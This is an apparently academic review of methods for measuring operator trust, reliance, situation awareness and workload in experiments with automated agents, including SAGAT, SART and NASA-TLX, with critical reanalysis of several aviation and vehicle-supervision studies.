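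The students filled in an 11-item version of the Jian checklist before and after the task. They also filled in Schaefer's human-robot trust scale, estimating what percentage of the time the robot would act as desired.

| Display | Modified checklist, before and after | Schaefer scale, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6, 52.7 | 65.6, 65.3 |
| Status and reasons | 57.2, 60.7 | 75.3, 79.0 |
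| Status, reasons and projections | 61.5, 60.1 | 73.8, 73.0 |

The change in trust differed significantly between groups on the checklist (p = .045), and Boyce and colleagues reported that trust rose only in the second group. The difference was not significant on the Schaefer scale (p = .677), so they would have reported no effect if they had used only that scale.

The two surveys differ much less in their averages than in their p-values. On both surveys, trust rose by three to four points in the second group and fell slightly in the other two. The Schaefer scores varied more from student to student, which makes a change of this size harder to detect. The checklist result is also fragile, because none of the follow-up comparisons between individual groups was significant. Boyce and colleagues say the work is better treated as a pilot study because it had so few students.

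The third survey was another variation on the checklist, with 16 questions about four things an automated system can do: gather information, analyse it, make decisions and carry them out. The students took it only at the end. Students with either of the fuller displays rated all four higher than the status-only group did, but Boyce and colleagues reported only the averages, without a significance test.

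The surveys may also differ because they measure different kinds of trust. A display that explains the vehicle's behaviour could make people more comfortable with it without changing how often they expect it to do the right thing. Experimenters can decide beforehand which kind they care about and choose the survey to match. This experiment could not show whether either kind affected reliance, because the students only watched the vehicle and answered questions about it.

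### Testing calibration

A rise in trust is an improvement only if operators previously trusted the agent less than it deserved. Boyce and colleagues predicted that more transparency would raise trust, and counted a rise as support for their design, as many papers do. But experimenters cannot tell from the rating whether operators had trusted the agent too little, so they need to vary how trustworthy the agent is.

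In the 193-operator vehicle experiment, Gegoff and colleagues gave some operators an agent that was 65% reliable and others one that was 90% reliable. They used the same 90 missions, with the same advice, in both conditions. Another 20 missions differed only in the accuracy of the agent's information and advice, and the last 10 were unique to each condition, to keep difficulty equal between the two.

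The identical missions are important because agreement with the agent can rise with its reliability even when nobody relies on it. Suppose an operator ignores the agent and is right on 82% of missions. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 60% of missions when the agent is right 65% of the time, and on about 76% when it is right 90% of the time. Comparing behaviour on the same missions, or separately for correct and wrong advice, removes this problem. Gegoff and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 90 identical missions and found the same effects, some of them stronger.

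Trust was higher with the more reliable agent, averaging 3.14 out of 5 compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one. The difference was more than one standard deviation under both displays. Some of it may come from the instructions, because Gegoff and colleagues told one group that the agent was "only reasonably reliable" and the other that it was "highly reliable" but not perfect. An experimenter who wants to know whether operators learn an agent's reliability from experience should give both groups the same description.

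Behaviour also depended on the display. The less reliable agent lowered the hit rate only with medium transparency, by about one standard deviation. The more reliable agent lowered correct rejections only with high transparency, from 76% to 65%. Trust ratings rose by similar amounts under both displays, so the ratings alone would not have shown this difference.

The hit rate here is a stricter measure than simple acceptance because operators had to choose Plan A correctly and also say whether the agent's information was accurate. Some of the lost hits may therefore come from operators who accepted the advice but misjudged the information behind it. The drop in correct rejections does not prove that operators trusted the agent too much. If checking takes effort, it is reasonable for operators to check a 90% reliable agent less often, as long as the errors they miss are not too serious.

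A rating of 3.14 also cannot show whether operators trusted the agent by the right amount, because it cannot be converted into a percentage. The experiment does show that trust moved in the right direction. To find out how far off operators are, experimenters can ask them what percentage of the recommendations they think were correct. Someone who answers 70% for an agent that was right 90% of the time has underestimated it by 20 points. These estimates measure beliefs about performance and leave out much of what people mean by trust, but they can be compared directly with the agent's actual accuracy.

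Reliability can also change during a session. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, it rose for one group and fell for another. The researchers expected trust to fall in both groups, since people who start with a poor agent may never come to trust it. Reliance should then also fall in both groups if it depends closely on trust, but rise in the group with the improving agent if operators respond directly to the agent's performance.

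Another approach is to correct operators' trust and see whether their decisions improve. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this with the vehicle task. Operators whose trust was inappropriate received feedback to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate, whereas higher transparency improved accuracy and raised trust. This is weak evidence against calibration as a goal, because the feedback gave operators no new information about which recommendations were wrong. It does suggest that a display that helps people check the advice is more effective than telling them to be more careful.

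### Do ratings predict reliance?

If trust guides reliance, operators who report more trust should accept more advice. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the evidence and found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low. An earlier version of the review, in Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports an average of .15, though the dissertation's discussion gives .13. Averaging the dissertation's 25 correlations with more weight for larger samples gives about .16, so weighting makes little difference.

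A correlation of .15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance between people. If the two follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, an operator with above-average trust has about a 55% chance of also being above average in reliance, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

The individual correlations range from −.23 to .71, but the extremes come from small samples. The .71 comes from a group of six people, and the same researchers found −.16 in another group of six. The two largest samples, of 360 people each, gave .30 and .09. The average also combines several kinds of behaviour, including agreeing with alarms, accepting the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, and switching the agent on.

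Trust and reliance may correlate only weakly even if trust matters. People in the same condition usually work with the same agent, so their trust may not differ much. Reliance scores based on few decisions are also noisy, which pulls the correlation towards zero. In the vehicle task, skill has a large effect too, because a good operator accepts correct advice whether or not they trust its source.

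In experiments that compared conditions with different agent reliability, both trust and reliance were higher when the agent was more reliable, but Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast. The exact ratio depends on how one converts trust ratings and the percentage of accepted advice to the same units. In the vehicle experiment, for instance, a 25-point increase in reliability raised trust by 21% of the length of the five-point scale and the hit rate by only 5 percentage points, from 88% to 93%. Trust therefore rose about four times as much as the hit rate, but the hit rate had little room to rise.

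If researchers combine operators who had a good agent with operators who had a poor one, the correlation between trust and reliance may be high simply because the better agent raised both. Calculating the correlation within each condition shows whether operators who trusted the same agent more also relied on it more. Patton also lists three papers whose analyses suggest that reliability affects reliance partly through trust. Those results fit the idea that trust guides behaviour, but researchers cannot assign people a set level of trust, so something else that changes with reliability, such as how useful people find the advice, could be responsible.

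Self-confidence may be part of the missing explanation. In one of Patton's own experiments, people managed a simulated warehouse and could choose whether to use automation. They used it more when their trust in it was high and their confidence in themselves was low. Someone who trusts an agent may still work alone if they think they can do better, and someone who doubts it may use it because they expect to do worse alone. Asking operators how well they think they could do the task unaided takes seconds and makes their trust ratings easier to interpret.

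### The study of 17 aviators

Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In each of four trials lasting about five minutes, the aviators handled four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and dealing with communications. They could hand any task to an automated system at any time, and the system prompted them to do so when their performance dropped below a threshold.

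The aviators rated their general propensity to trust automation before the trials and filled in the Jian checklist after each one. Those with a higher propensity gave higher checklist ratings (p = .047). But neither rating predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they followed a prompt.

The type of task mattered much more. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. Resource management and tracking need continual attention, so they are the obvious tasks to hand over. Aviators were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload.

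Ranes and colleagues conclude that self-reported trust is a poor predictor of how aviators use automation, but their results are compatible with no relationship, a weak one like the .15 correlation in Patton's review, or a moderately strong one. With 17 people, a simple correlation between two scores would have to be about .48 to reach significance. A study would need around 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .15. The repeated trials add some information about current trust, but each aviator had only one score for general propensity to trust.

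The study is also a limited test of calibration. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, and aviators used it about equally at both levels. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. The aviators also had four tasks to manage and may not have noticed the difference in five minutes. Ranes and colleagues report no test of whether trust ratings changed with reliability, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

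Task scores were 1.06 points higher for every additional 10% of the time that the automation was on (p < .001). The aviators decided when to use it, so this association does not establish that the automation improved their scores. The prompts also appeared when an aviator was already doing badly, which could make the automation look less helpful than it was. Trust ratings alone would not have shown how much the aviators used the automation, or that greater use was associated with better performance.

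### Why ask about trust at all?

Patton lists several papers that drop the questionnaire and treat reliance as the measure of trust. The low correlation between ratings and reliance is also an argument against this, because it means that reliance is a poor guide to the attitude people report.

*Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) argues for ratings because researchers can attribute an action to trust only after analysing the whole situation. For example, an aviator who hands over tracking may believe the system is excellent at it, or may believe it is mediocre but need a free hand for something else. Aviators with these different beliefs would probably act differently if their workload fell or another system became available, but a record of what they switched on does not show which belief they held.

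Patton adds that trust affects how people experience the work. An operator who has to depend on an agent they distrust may feel more stress and spend more time watching it and less on other tasks. Trust could therefore plausibly matter even where it doesn't affect how much advice people accept, but an experiment would need to measure the stress or the neglect of other tasks to confirm this.

### Gaze as a sign of trust

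Operators who trust an agent should spend less time watching it or checking the data behind its advice. Unlike a questionnaire, eye tracking can record this monitoring from moment to moment without interrupting the task. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring, stronger than the correlation between trust and reliance, and suggested that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

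That is a strong conclusion to draw from so little data. The figure comes from three correlations in two studies, one of 35 people and one of six, with two of the correlations from the larger study. Patton left out a fourth correlation, of +.35, from a study in which people who trusted the automation more were also more likely to look up additional information. Excluding it is arguably reasonable because those people had to request the information, which takes more effort than a glance. Including it weakens the average correlation to −.14.

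Even if gaze correlates strongly with trust, an operator may look at the Recommender's bar graph less for other reasons, such as the graph being easy to read or another task needing their attention. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that operators with the more transparent display checked it less when the agent was more reliable, and they recommend using eye tracking to find out. Eye tracking could also show whether operators looked at the missing hazard symbol before they accepted the wrong vehicle. If they did, they may not have understood what they saw, and lower trust would not have fixed that.

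## Measuring situation awareness

To find out what operators have understood, experimenters have to ask them. They can stop the task to ask questions, ask while it runs, or have operators rate their own awareness afterwards.

### Stopping the task

The best-known method of measuring situation awareness by pausing the task is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s. Before the experiment, the experimenters list what an operator needs to know to do the task well, and write questions whose correct answers the simulator can record. During the task, the simulation freezes at a moment the operator cannot predict, and the screen goes blank. The operator answers a few questions from memory, then resumes the task. Afterwards, the experimenters compare the answers with the simulator's record. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing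 Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used this method with US Army aviators. The screen turned white for the questions, and the aviators saw a countdown before the task resumed.

Suppose an operator is supervising four uninhabited vehicles at once, on a longer mission than those in the vehicle task. One freeze might produce these answers:

| Level | Question | Correct answer | Operator's answer | Score |
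|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How much fuel does Vehicle 2 have? | 42% | 45% | 0.7 |
| Perception | Which vehicle has stopped? | Vehicle 4 | Vehicle 4 | 1 |
| Comprehension | Which vehicles have routes that cross the storm? | Vehicles 2 and 3 | Vehicle 2 | 0 |
| Comprehension | Why does the agent prefer Vehicle 1 for the next search? | Lower fuel use | Lower fuel use | 1 |
| Projection | In how many minutes will Vehicle 3 reach its search area? | 6 | 9 | 0.5 |
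| Projection | Which vehicle will need to refuel first? | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 4 | 0 |

Multiple-choice answers score 1 or 0. Numerical answers can earn partial credit, calculated as 1 − e/L, where e is the error and L is the smallest error that scores 0. If L is 10 percentage points for fuel and 6 minutes for arrival time, the operator's errors of 3 percentage points and 3 minutes score 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 and 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The operator's average scores are 0.85 for perception, 0.50 for comprehension and 0.25 for projection. A single average of 0.53 would hide that this operator reads the screen well but is poor at predicting what comes next.

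The storm question shows why experimenters should set the scoring rules in advance. The operator named one of the two affected vehicles and got no credit. Scoring each vehicle separately would give the operator three out of four, but it would also give two out of four to an operator who named no vehicles.

A score based on only a few questions is also very noisy. If an operator has a 70% chance of getting each question right, their score on ten questions will typically differ from 70% by about 14 percentage points through luck alone. One or two freezes are therefore too few to measure an individual's situation awareness well.

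The main drawback of SAGAT is that it interrupts the task. Operators may lose their place or benefit from the rest, and they learn from the questions what to watch for. Experimenters can check for these effects by running some sessions without freezes and comparing performance. SAGAT also relies on memory, so it can underrate an operator who doesn't memorise the fuel level because they know where to find it. Missions in the vehicle task last at most a minute, so it would be sensible to put the freezes in separate missions and leave those missions out of the accuracy scores.

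### Asking while the task runs

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) keeps the task running and the screen visible. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when they have a moment. Experimenters record how long the operator takes to accept, which reflects how busy the operator is, and how long the operator then takes to answer. Operators who know the answer, or know where to look for it, should answer faster. If an operator accepts after four seconds and takes another three seconds to correctly name the next vehicle to refuel, the awareness score for that question is three seconds.

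Experimenters usually average response times for correct answers only, so they need to report accuracy as well. An operator who gets nine out of ten questions right in an average of 4 seconds is probably more aware than one who gets six right in an average of 2.5 seconds, even though the second operator is faster.

SPAM also disturbs the task. Each question takes attention away from it and can alert the operator to something they had missed. For example, a question about fuel prompts the operator to check the fuel. Operators may also leave questions unanswered when they are overloaded, which is probably when their awareness is worst, so the average excludes the most important moments.

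In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a simpler version in which the questions arrived as messages from a military commander. They measured awareness by the accuracy of the answers, not by response time. Disguising the questions as part of the job makes them less artificial, though answering them still takes time.

In one of their published questions, the answer key doesn't match the options. The question asks which vehicle or object was next to a garbage truck. The key gives the answer as option C, "2 Male Civilians", but option C in the list is a fuel truck. This may be only a printing error, but the same mistake in the scoring software would mark every well-informed operator wrong.

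### Self-ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is the easiest to run, because operators just fill in a questionnaire after the task. The common version has ten ratings from 1 to 7. Three are about the demands of the situation, four about how much attention the operator had to give, and three about how well they understood what was going on. The total is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

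SART partly measures workload, because the score falls as rated demand rises. An operator whose ratings total 16 for understanding, 15 for demand and 20 for supply scores 16 − (15 − 20) = 21, on a scale from −14 to 46. If the same operator had found the task easier and rated demand at 10, the score would have been 26, even if they knew no more about the vehicles.

The bigger problem with self-ratings such as SART is that operators cannot account for things they don't know they missed. Someone who never noticed a storm has no reason to give a low rating. In the study by Vogl and colleagues, average SAGAT scores for comprehension ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 across four versions of the system, while average SART ratings of understanding stayed between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 7. The aviators rated their understanding slightly higher with the version that had the lowest SAGAT comprehension score than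 with the version that had the highest, although none of the differences in SART ratings was significant.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe another experiment in which the two methods gave different results. Higher transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART ratings. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

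Confidence is still worth measuring, because an operator who is wrong but certain is less likely to check than one who is unsure. Experimenters can measure it directly by asking operators how sure they are of each SAGAT answer.

### Does awareness predict good decisions?

If situation awareness matters for performance, people with higher awareness scores should usually perform better. Researchers disagree about how strong this relationship is. Endsley concluded from a meta-analysis of SAGAT and SPAM that SAGAT predicts performance well and is the better of the two methods. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues objected that Endsley had averaged only the statistically significant correlations. In their later meta-analysis, the average relationship was modest.

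The objection is serious. In an experiment with 24 people, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant. If every experiment were that size, the significant positive correlations would average at least .40, even if the true correlation were only .15.

Experiments by Wright and colleagues show that the content of the questions also matters. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles and watched camera feeds for threats. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, and 6 of the suggestions were wrong. In the first experiment, one group of 20 saw only the suggestions. A second group of 20 also saw the reason for each one, such as a possible bomb on the road, and a third group saw the reason and how long ago the agent had received the information.

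| | Suggestion only | Suggestion and reason | Suggestion, reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct decisions (out of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Perception score | 1.35 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| Comprehension score | 11.40 | 13.15 | 11.20 |
| Projection score | 1.90 | 3.85 | 6.15 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
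| Usability rating (8 to 56) | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

When the agent gave reasons for its suggestions, people accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong ones (p = .001). Adding the age of the information brought most of these errors back (p = .016). Wright and colleagues call accepting wrong suggestions complacency. They think the extra detail made the situation more ambiguous, so people deferred to the agent.

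The perception scores do not fit this pattern. The group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions had the lowest perception score, and the third group scored significantly higher (p = .019). Wright and colleagues suggest that the third group watched their surroundings at the expense of their other duties. But the perception questions were also about things like how many dump trucks the convoy had passed and who was standing next to them, and someone could ignore these details and still choose the right route. If experimenters want to use awareness scores to explain decisions, they need to ask about the information those decisions depend on. In the vehicle task, that would include whether a thunderstorm is on a vehicle's route and whether the Recommender has counted it.

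The comprehension questions were more closely related to the decision. People were asked why they were on their current route and chose from a list of hazards. Their scores followed the same pattern as their decisions, but the differences were not significant. RoboLeader's messages may also have given away some of the answers, since the second and third groups had already read which hazard led the agent to recommend a change. A better test would require people to work out the answer from both the agent's message and the map.

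To measure projection, the experimenters asked people to rate how safe their route would be. Scores rose with each addition to the display (p = .041 for the trend), including the addition that made decisions worse. A display can therefore increase awareness scores without improving decisions. Because these are group averages, they do not show whether the more aware people within each group made better decisions.

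Trust and usability ratings were lowest in the group that made the best decisions. Wright and colleagues think this group was more critical of the agent. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between groups.

In the second experiment, 60 new participants saw hazards on both the current route and the suggested alternative, and the agent's explanations were longer. People now accepted only 0.9 to 1.5 wrong suggestions on average, but they rejected three to four of the 12 correct ones, compared with about one in the first experiment. They made 13.2 to 13.4 correct decisions out of 18, fewer than any group in the first experiment. Neither the number of wrong suggestions accepted nor any of the awareness scores differed significantly between groups. Knowing more about the routes seems to have made people more willing to overrule the agent without making them better at choosing.

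Ability also affected awareness. In the first experiment, skill at mentally rotating cubes accounted for 13% of the variation in perception scores. Experimenters who test each display on a different group can measure such skills to check that no group has an advantage.

### The study of 24 aviators

Vogl and colleagues studied adaptive automation, which takes over tasks when the operator is busy and gives them back when the workload drops. The participants were 24 aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They did the same four kinds of task as the aviators in the trust study by Ranes and colleagues: tracking, resource management, system monitoring and communications. The automation estimated their workload from the combination of tasks in progress.

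The experiment crossed two types of display with two types of handoff. The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the workload estimate and the thresholds at which the agent would act, and gave the aviator some control over the agent's decisions. The opaque display had only the automation switches. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff and the aviator decided what to do. With forced handoffs, the agent made the change itself and the aviator had no control over it. Each aviator used all four combinations for ten minutes each.

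| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (SAGAT, 0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| System monitoring score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
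| Communications score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Gaze on resource management while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

Higher awareness and performance scores are better. Vogl and colleagues conclude that opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection, voluntary handoffs preserved comprehension, and transparent displays raised workload. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for Army aviation.

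The averages reported by Vogl and colleagues support only part of their description. Comprehension was higher with opaque displays than with transparent ones (0.78 versus 0.70), and higher with voluntary handoffs than with forced ones (0.84 versus 0.64). But projection was much higher with transparent displays than with opaque ones (0.63 versus 0.29), a highly significant difference in the opposite direction to the one they describe.

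The workload result has the same problem. Transparency had a significant effect in a combined analysis of ten workload measures (p = .002), but only multitasking efficiency and system monitoring differed significantly between the displays when the measures were analysed individually. Both were better with the transparent display. Workload ratings, pupil size and heart measurements did not differ significantly.

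A mix-up between positive and negative signs could explain both contradictions. Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, and then combined the measures using positive and negative weights. Projection has a negative weight in the combined awareness score, so the higher score for opaque displays points to worse projection, but Vogl and colleagues interpret it as better. Mislabelled columns are a less likely explanation, because swapping the opaque and transparent labels would make the projection averages match the conclusions but make the comprehension averages contradict them. Unless the researchers can explain the contradictions, the study is not good evidence that transparent displays harm projection or raise workload.

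The projection scores are hard to interpret. One question was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which appeared every 30 seconds. An aviator could answer it by keeping track of time, without predicting anything about the four tasks. The scores with the opaque display and forced handoffs are also strange, because an average of 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.41 is possible on a scale from 0 to 1 only if nearly every aviator scored close to 0 or 1.

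The evidence for voluntary handoffs is better, but the comprehension result may be partly due to the questions. One question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Aviators who had flipped the switches themselves could remember doing it, whereas those with forced handoffs had to notice what the agent had done. That is an advantage of voluntary handoffs, but it does not mean the aviators understood the rest of the situation better. Perception was lower with voluntary handoffs (0.56, versus 0.64 with forced ones, p = .020), perhaps because deciding about the switches took attention away from the tasks.

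Communications scores were much higher with voluntary handoffs (p < .001), possibly because aviators could choose when to hand that task over. A combined measure of trust also favoured voluntary handoffs (p = .002), although trust ratings barely changed. The clearest difference on a single measure was that aviators spent less time looking at resource management while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues count as a sign of trust. Yet they also count frequent glances at resource management as a sign of good awareness, so the same glance could raise an aviator's awareness score and lower their trust score.

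### Other experiments on transparency and awareness

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 peer-reviewed experiments on transparency published up to January 2021. Nine measured situation awareness. Some of these found that transparency improved it and others found no effect, but none found that transparency reduced it. Only two of the 17 experiments found an increase in workload, and one of those increases came mainly from ratings of physical demand, possibly because there was more text to read. These results are much closer to the averages in the Army study than to its conclusions.

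The review is less useful for predicting how much a particular display will help. It sorts results into improvements, declines and no effect because many of the experiments did not report enough statistics to combine. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and finding no effect in a very small sample is weak evidence that there is none. Six of the experiments asked operators to respond to an agent's proposals, as in the vehicle task, but only one of those, the experiment in which SAGAT and SART disagreed, measured awareness.

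Where information appears may matter as much as how much is shown. The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. In the second, operators rated their awareness higher when they heard spoken feedback on which equipment had failed and why. In the third, separate displays showed the activities of an agent that was running the whole plant. Awareness did not improve, and operators detected fewer deviations in the plant's processes. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant itself. Experimenters who test a fuller display should therefore score questions about the agent separately from questions about the task, because operators may learn more about one while losing track of the other.

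## Measuring workload

Experimenters who ask operators to rate their workload usually use the NASA Task Load Index. Hart and Staveland introduced this questionnaire in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988), after three years of research on laboratory tasks and aircraft simulations.

After a task, the operator marks six lines, which the experimenters convert to ratings from 0 to 100:

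- Mental demand: how much thinking, calculating, remembering and searching the task required.
- Physical demand: how much physical activity it required.
- Temporal demand: how much time pressure the operator felt.
- Performance: how successful the operator thinks they were.
- Effort: how hard they had to work to perform at that level.
- Frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt.

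The performance line runs from good to poor, so a low number means that the operator felt successful. Hart and Staveland warn that this can confuse people. An operator who means to mark 10, for good performance, but marks 90 raises the average of the six ratings by about 13 points.

The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six factors and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5.

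| | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | 295 | 15 | 985 |

The weighted score is 985/15, or 65.7. The unweighted score, often called the Raw TLX, is the average of the six ratings, which is 295/6, or 49.2.

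### Weighted and unweighted scores

These two scores differ by 16.5 points even though they come from the same operator and task. The operator works at a screen, so physical demand is low and has no weight in the weighted score, but it still counts for a sixth of the unweighted score. If one team published the weighted score and another the unweighted score, readers could easily think the second team's task was much easier.

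The scoring method can even reverse a comparison within one experiment. Suppose a new display lowers mental demand to 70 and temporal demand to 65, but requires enough clicking to raise physical demand to 40. If nothing else changes, the weighted score falls from 65.7 to 61.0, while the unweighted score rises from 49.2 to 51.7. Experimenters should therefore choose a method before they collect data and name it in the paper. They can also publish the average of each of the six ratings so that readers can calculate the unweighted score.

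The evidence does not clearly favour either the weighted or the unweighted NASA-TLX score. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) looked at 29 studies that compared the two and concluded that "you can take your pick". Some studies found the unweighted score more sensitive to differences in workload, some found it less sensitive, and others found no difference.

*Weight watchers*, a paper on the pairwise comparisons used to set the weights, points out that operators cannot directly say that two factors matter equally. An operator who answers consistently always ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the top factor gets a third of the total weight whether it matters slightly more than the next one or ten times as much.

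It is also unclear when operators should make the comparisons. The 1988 chapter recommends asking them after the task what made it demanding, because weights based on people's general ideas of workload had not worked well enough. Yet Hart's 2006 paper describes people making the comparisons at the start of a study, based on their personal definition of workload. Weighted scores from two papers could therefore mean different things.

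For most experiments with one task and several displays, the unweighted score is the better choice. It saves the operator 15 decisions, and *Synthetic TLX* (2026) describes it as common practice. An experimenter who uses weights should apply the same set to every display, because different weights could change the score even when the ratings are the same.

### Criticism of the index

In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) questioned how researchers in human-computer interaction use the index. They examined a random sample of 75 papers from CHI, the field's main conference. Only 14 papers reported using the unweighted score and two the weighted one. Most of the rest gave too little detail to tell which score was used. Fourteen papers had modified the scales, for instance by using 7 or 10 points, and two treated the mental demand rating alone as a measure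 of workload.

Babaei and colleagues also tested whether the index responds to difficulty. They had 98 people type with a single key while a highlight moved across groups of letters. Each group stayed lit for 1,000 milliseconds in the easy version and 500 in the hard one, and each person used only one version. People in the hard version needed more than twice as many highlight steps per character (11.81, compared with 5.64). Their average workload score was nevertheless lower (48, compared with 52), although the difference was not significant.

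This is weaker evidence against the index than it seems. Each step in the hard version took half as long, so the averages work out at about 5.9 seconds per character, compared with 5.6 in the easy version. People missed more letters but waited less time for the next chance, so the hard version may not have felt much harder. They also hadn't tried the other version, so they couldn't compare the two. Because scores varied so much between people, the experiment would probably have missed a true difference of less than about ten points. Many experiments on human-agent teams are smaller than this one, so those that give each group a different display could easily miss a difference of that size.

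A single score is also hard to interpret. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and another review that found two groups who scored 12.0 and 14.8 for only waiting. Hart knows of no generally accepted "redline" above which workload is too high. Researchers can therefore compare scores to see which of two displays felt harder to the same operators, but they can't conclude from a score of 60 alone that an operator is overloaded.

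Workload ratings may not be evenly spaced either, so a rise from 40 to 50 may not represent the same extra workload as a rise from 80 to 90. Hart and Staveland acknowledged this in 1988, and Babaei and colleagues cite later evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve. Claims that one display "reduced workload by 20%" therefore have little meaning.

### Single ratings, second tasks and physiological signals

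Experimenters can also ask one question after every trial, such as "How hard was that mission, from 0 to 100?" Answering takes perhaps five seconds, so it would add about 12 minutes to a session of 150 vehicle missions. The six ratings together take up to a minute, which would add as much as two and a half hours.

Frequent ratings can reveal peaks that an average hides. Operators might rate their workload at 50 on every mission with one display, but with another rate it at 40 on four missions out of five and 90 on the other. Both displays average 50, but only the second produces a workload that could overwhelm the operator. A questionnaire at the end may miss this, because people remember recent experiences best.

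A single rating of overall workload captures much of what the full index measures. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, the six ratings together accounted for 86% of the variation in the single rating. But that study had only six participants, and the single rating generally varied more from person to person than the weighted score did. A single rating also cannot show whether the difficulty came from time pressure, calculation or something else.

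Giving the operator a second task measures spare capacity more directly. Suppose operators also have to listen for their call sign on a radio. If they catch 95% of the calls with one display and 80% with another, and choose vehicles equally well with both, the second display probably leaves them less spare attention. Experimenters need to score both tasks, because operators might answer more calls by neglecting the missions. They should also tell operators which task has priority and measure how well operators do the radio task by itself.

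The choice of second task affects which kinds of overload an experiment can detect. *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) describes a model in which people have separate resources for seeing and hearing, for verbal and spatial information, and for perceiving and responding. Under this model, a radio task may interfere little with reading a map, so it could miss visual overload. A second task on the screen would be more likely to detect the overload, but would also disrupt the missions more. The method's main drawback is that it changes the job, so operators' accuracy with the second task may differ from their accuracy without it.

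Experimenters can record physiological signals from second to second without asking the operator questions. Heart rate tends to rise with effort, but it also rises with movement and anxiety. Pupils widen when people think hard and narrow in bright light, so a high-transparency display that fills a dark screen with a white graph could shrink operators' pupils even if it made them work harder. Experimenters therefore have to match the brightness of the displays and record each person's resting values. They also have to pay for the equipment and discard data when a sensor slips or an operator looks away.

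Physiological signals such as heart rate cannot show whether operators' workload ratings are correct. Matthews et al. (2019) suggest that the ratings may describe how people perceive themselves, and that these perceptions are only loosely related to brain activity. If ratings rise while heart rate stays the same, the operator may still find the work unpleasant enough to want a different display.

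### When workload and performance diverge

People often perform worse when their workload is higher, but not always. Yeh and Wickens describe an earlier tracking experiment in which people performed better on two easy tasks at once than on a single hard task, yet rated the two easy tasks as more work, a mismatch they call dissociation.

In *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, Wickens and Yeh (1988) explain why workload ratings and performance can diverge. Ratings mainly reflect how much effort people put in and how much they have to hold in mind. Performance also depends on how efficiently they use that effort and whether their tasks compete for the same resources. Coordinating two tasks takes effort even if each is easy, which raises the rating. But two visual tasks can badly disrupt each other without feeling much harder than a visual task paired with a listening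 task.

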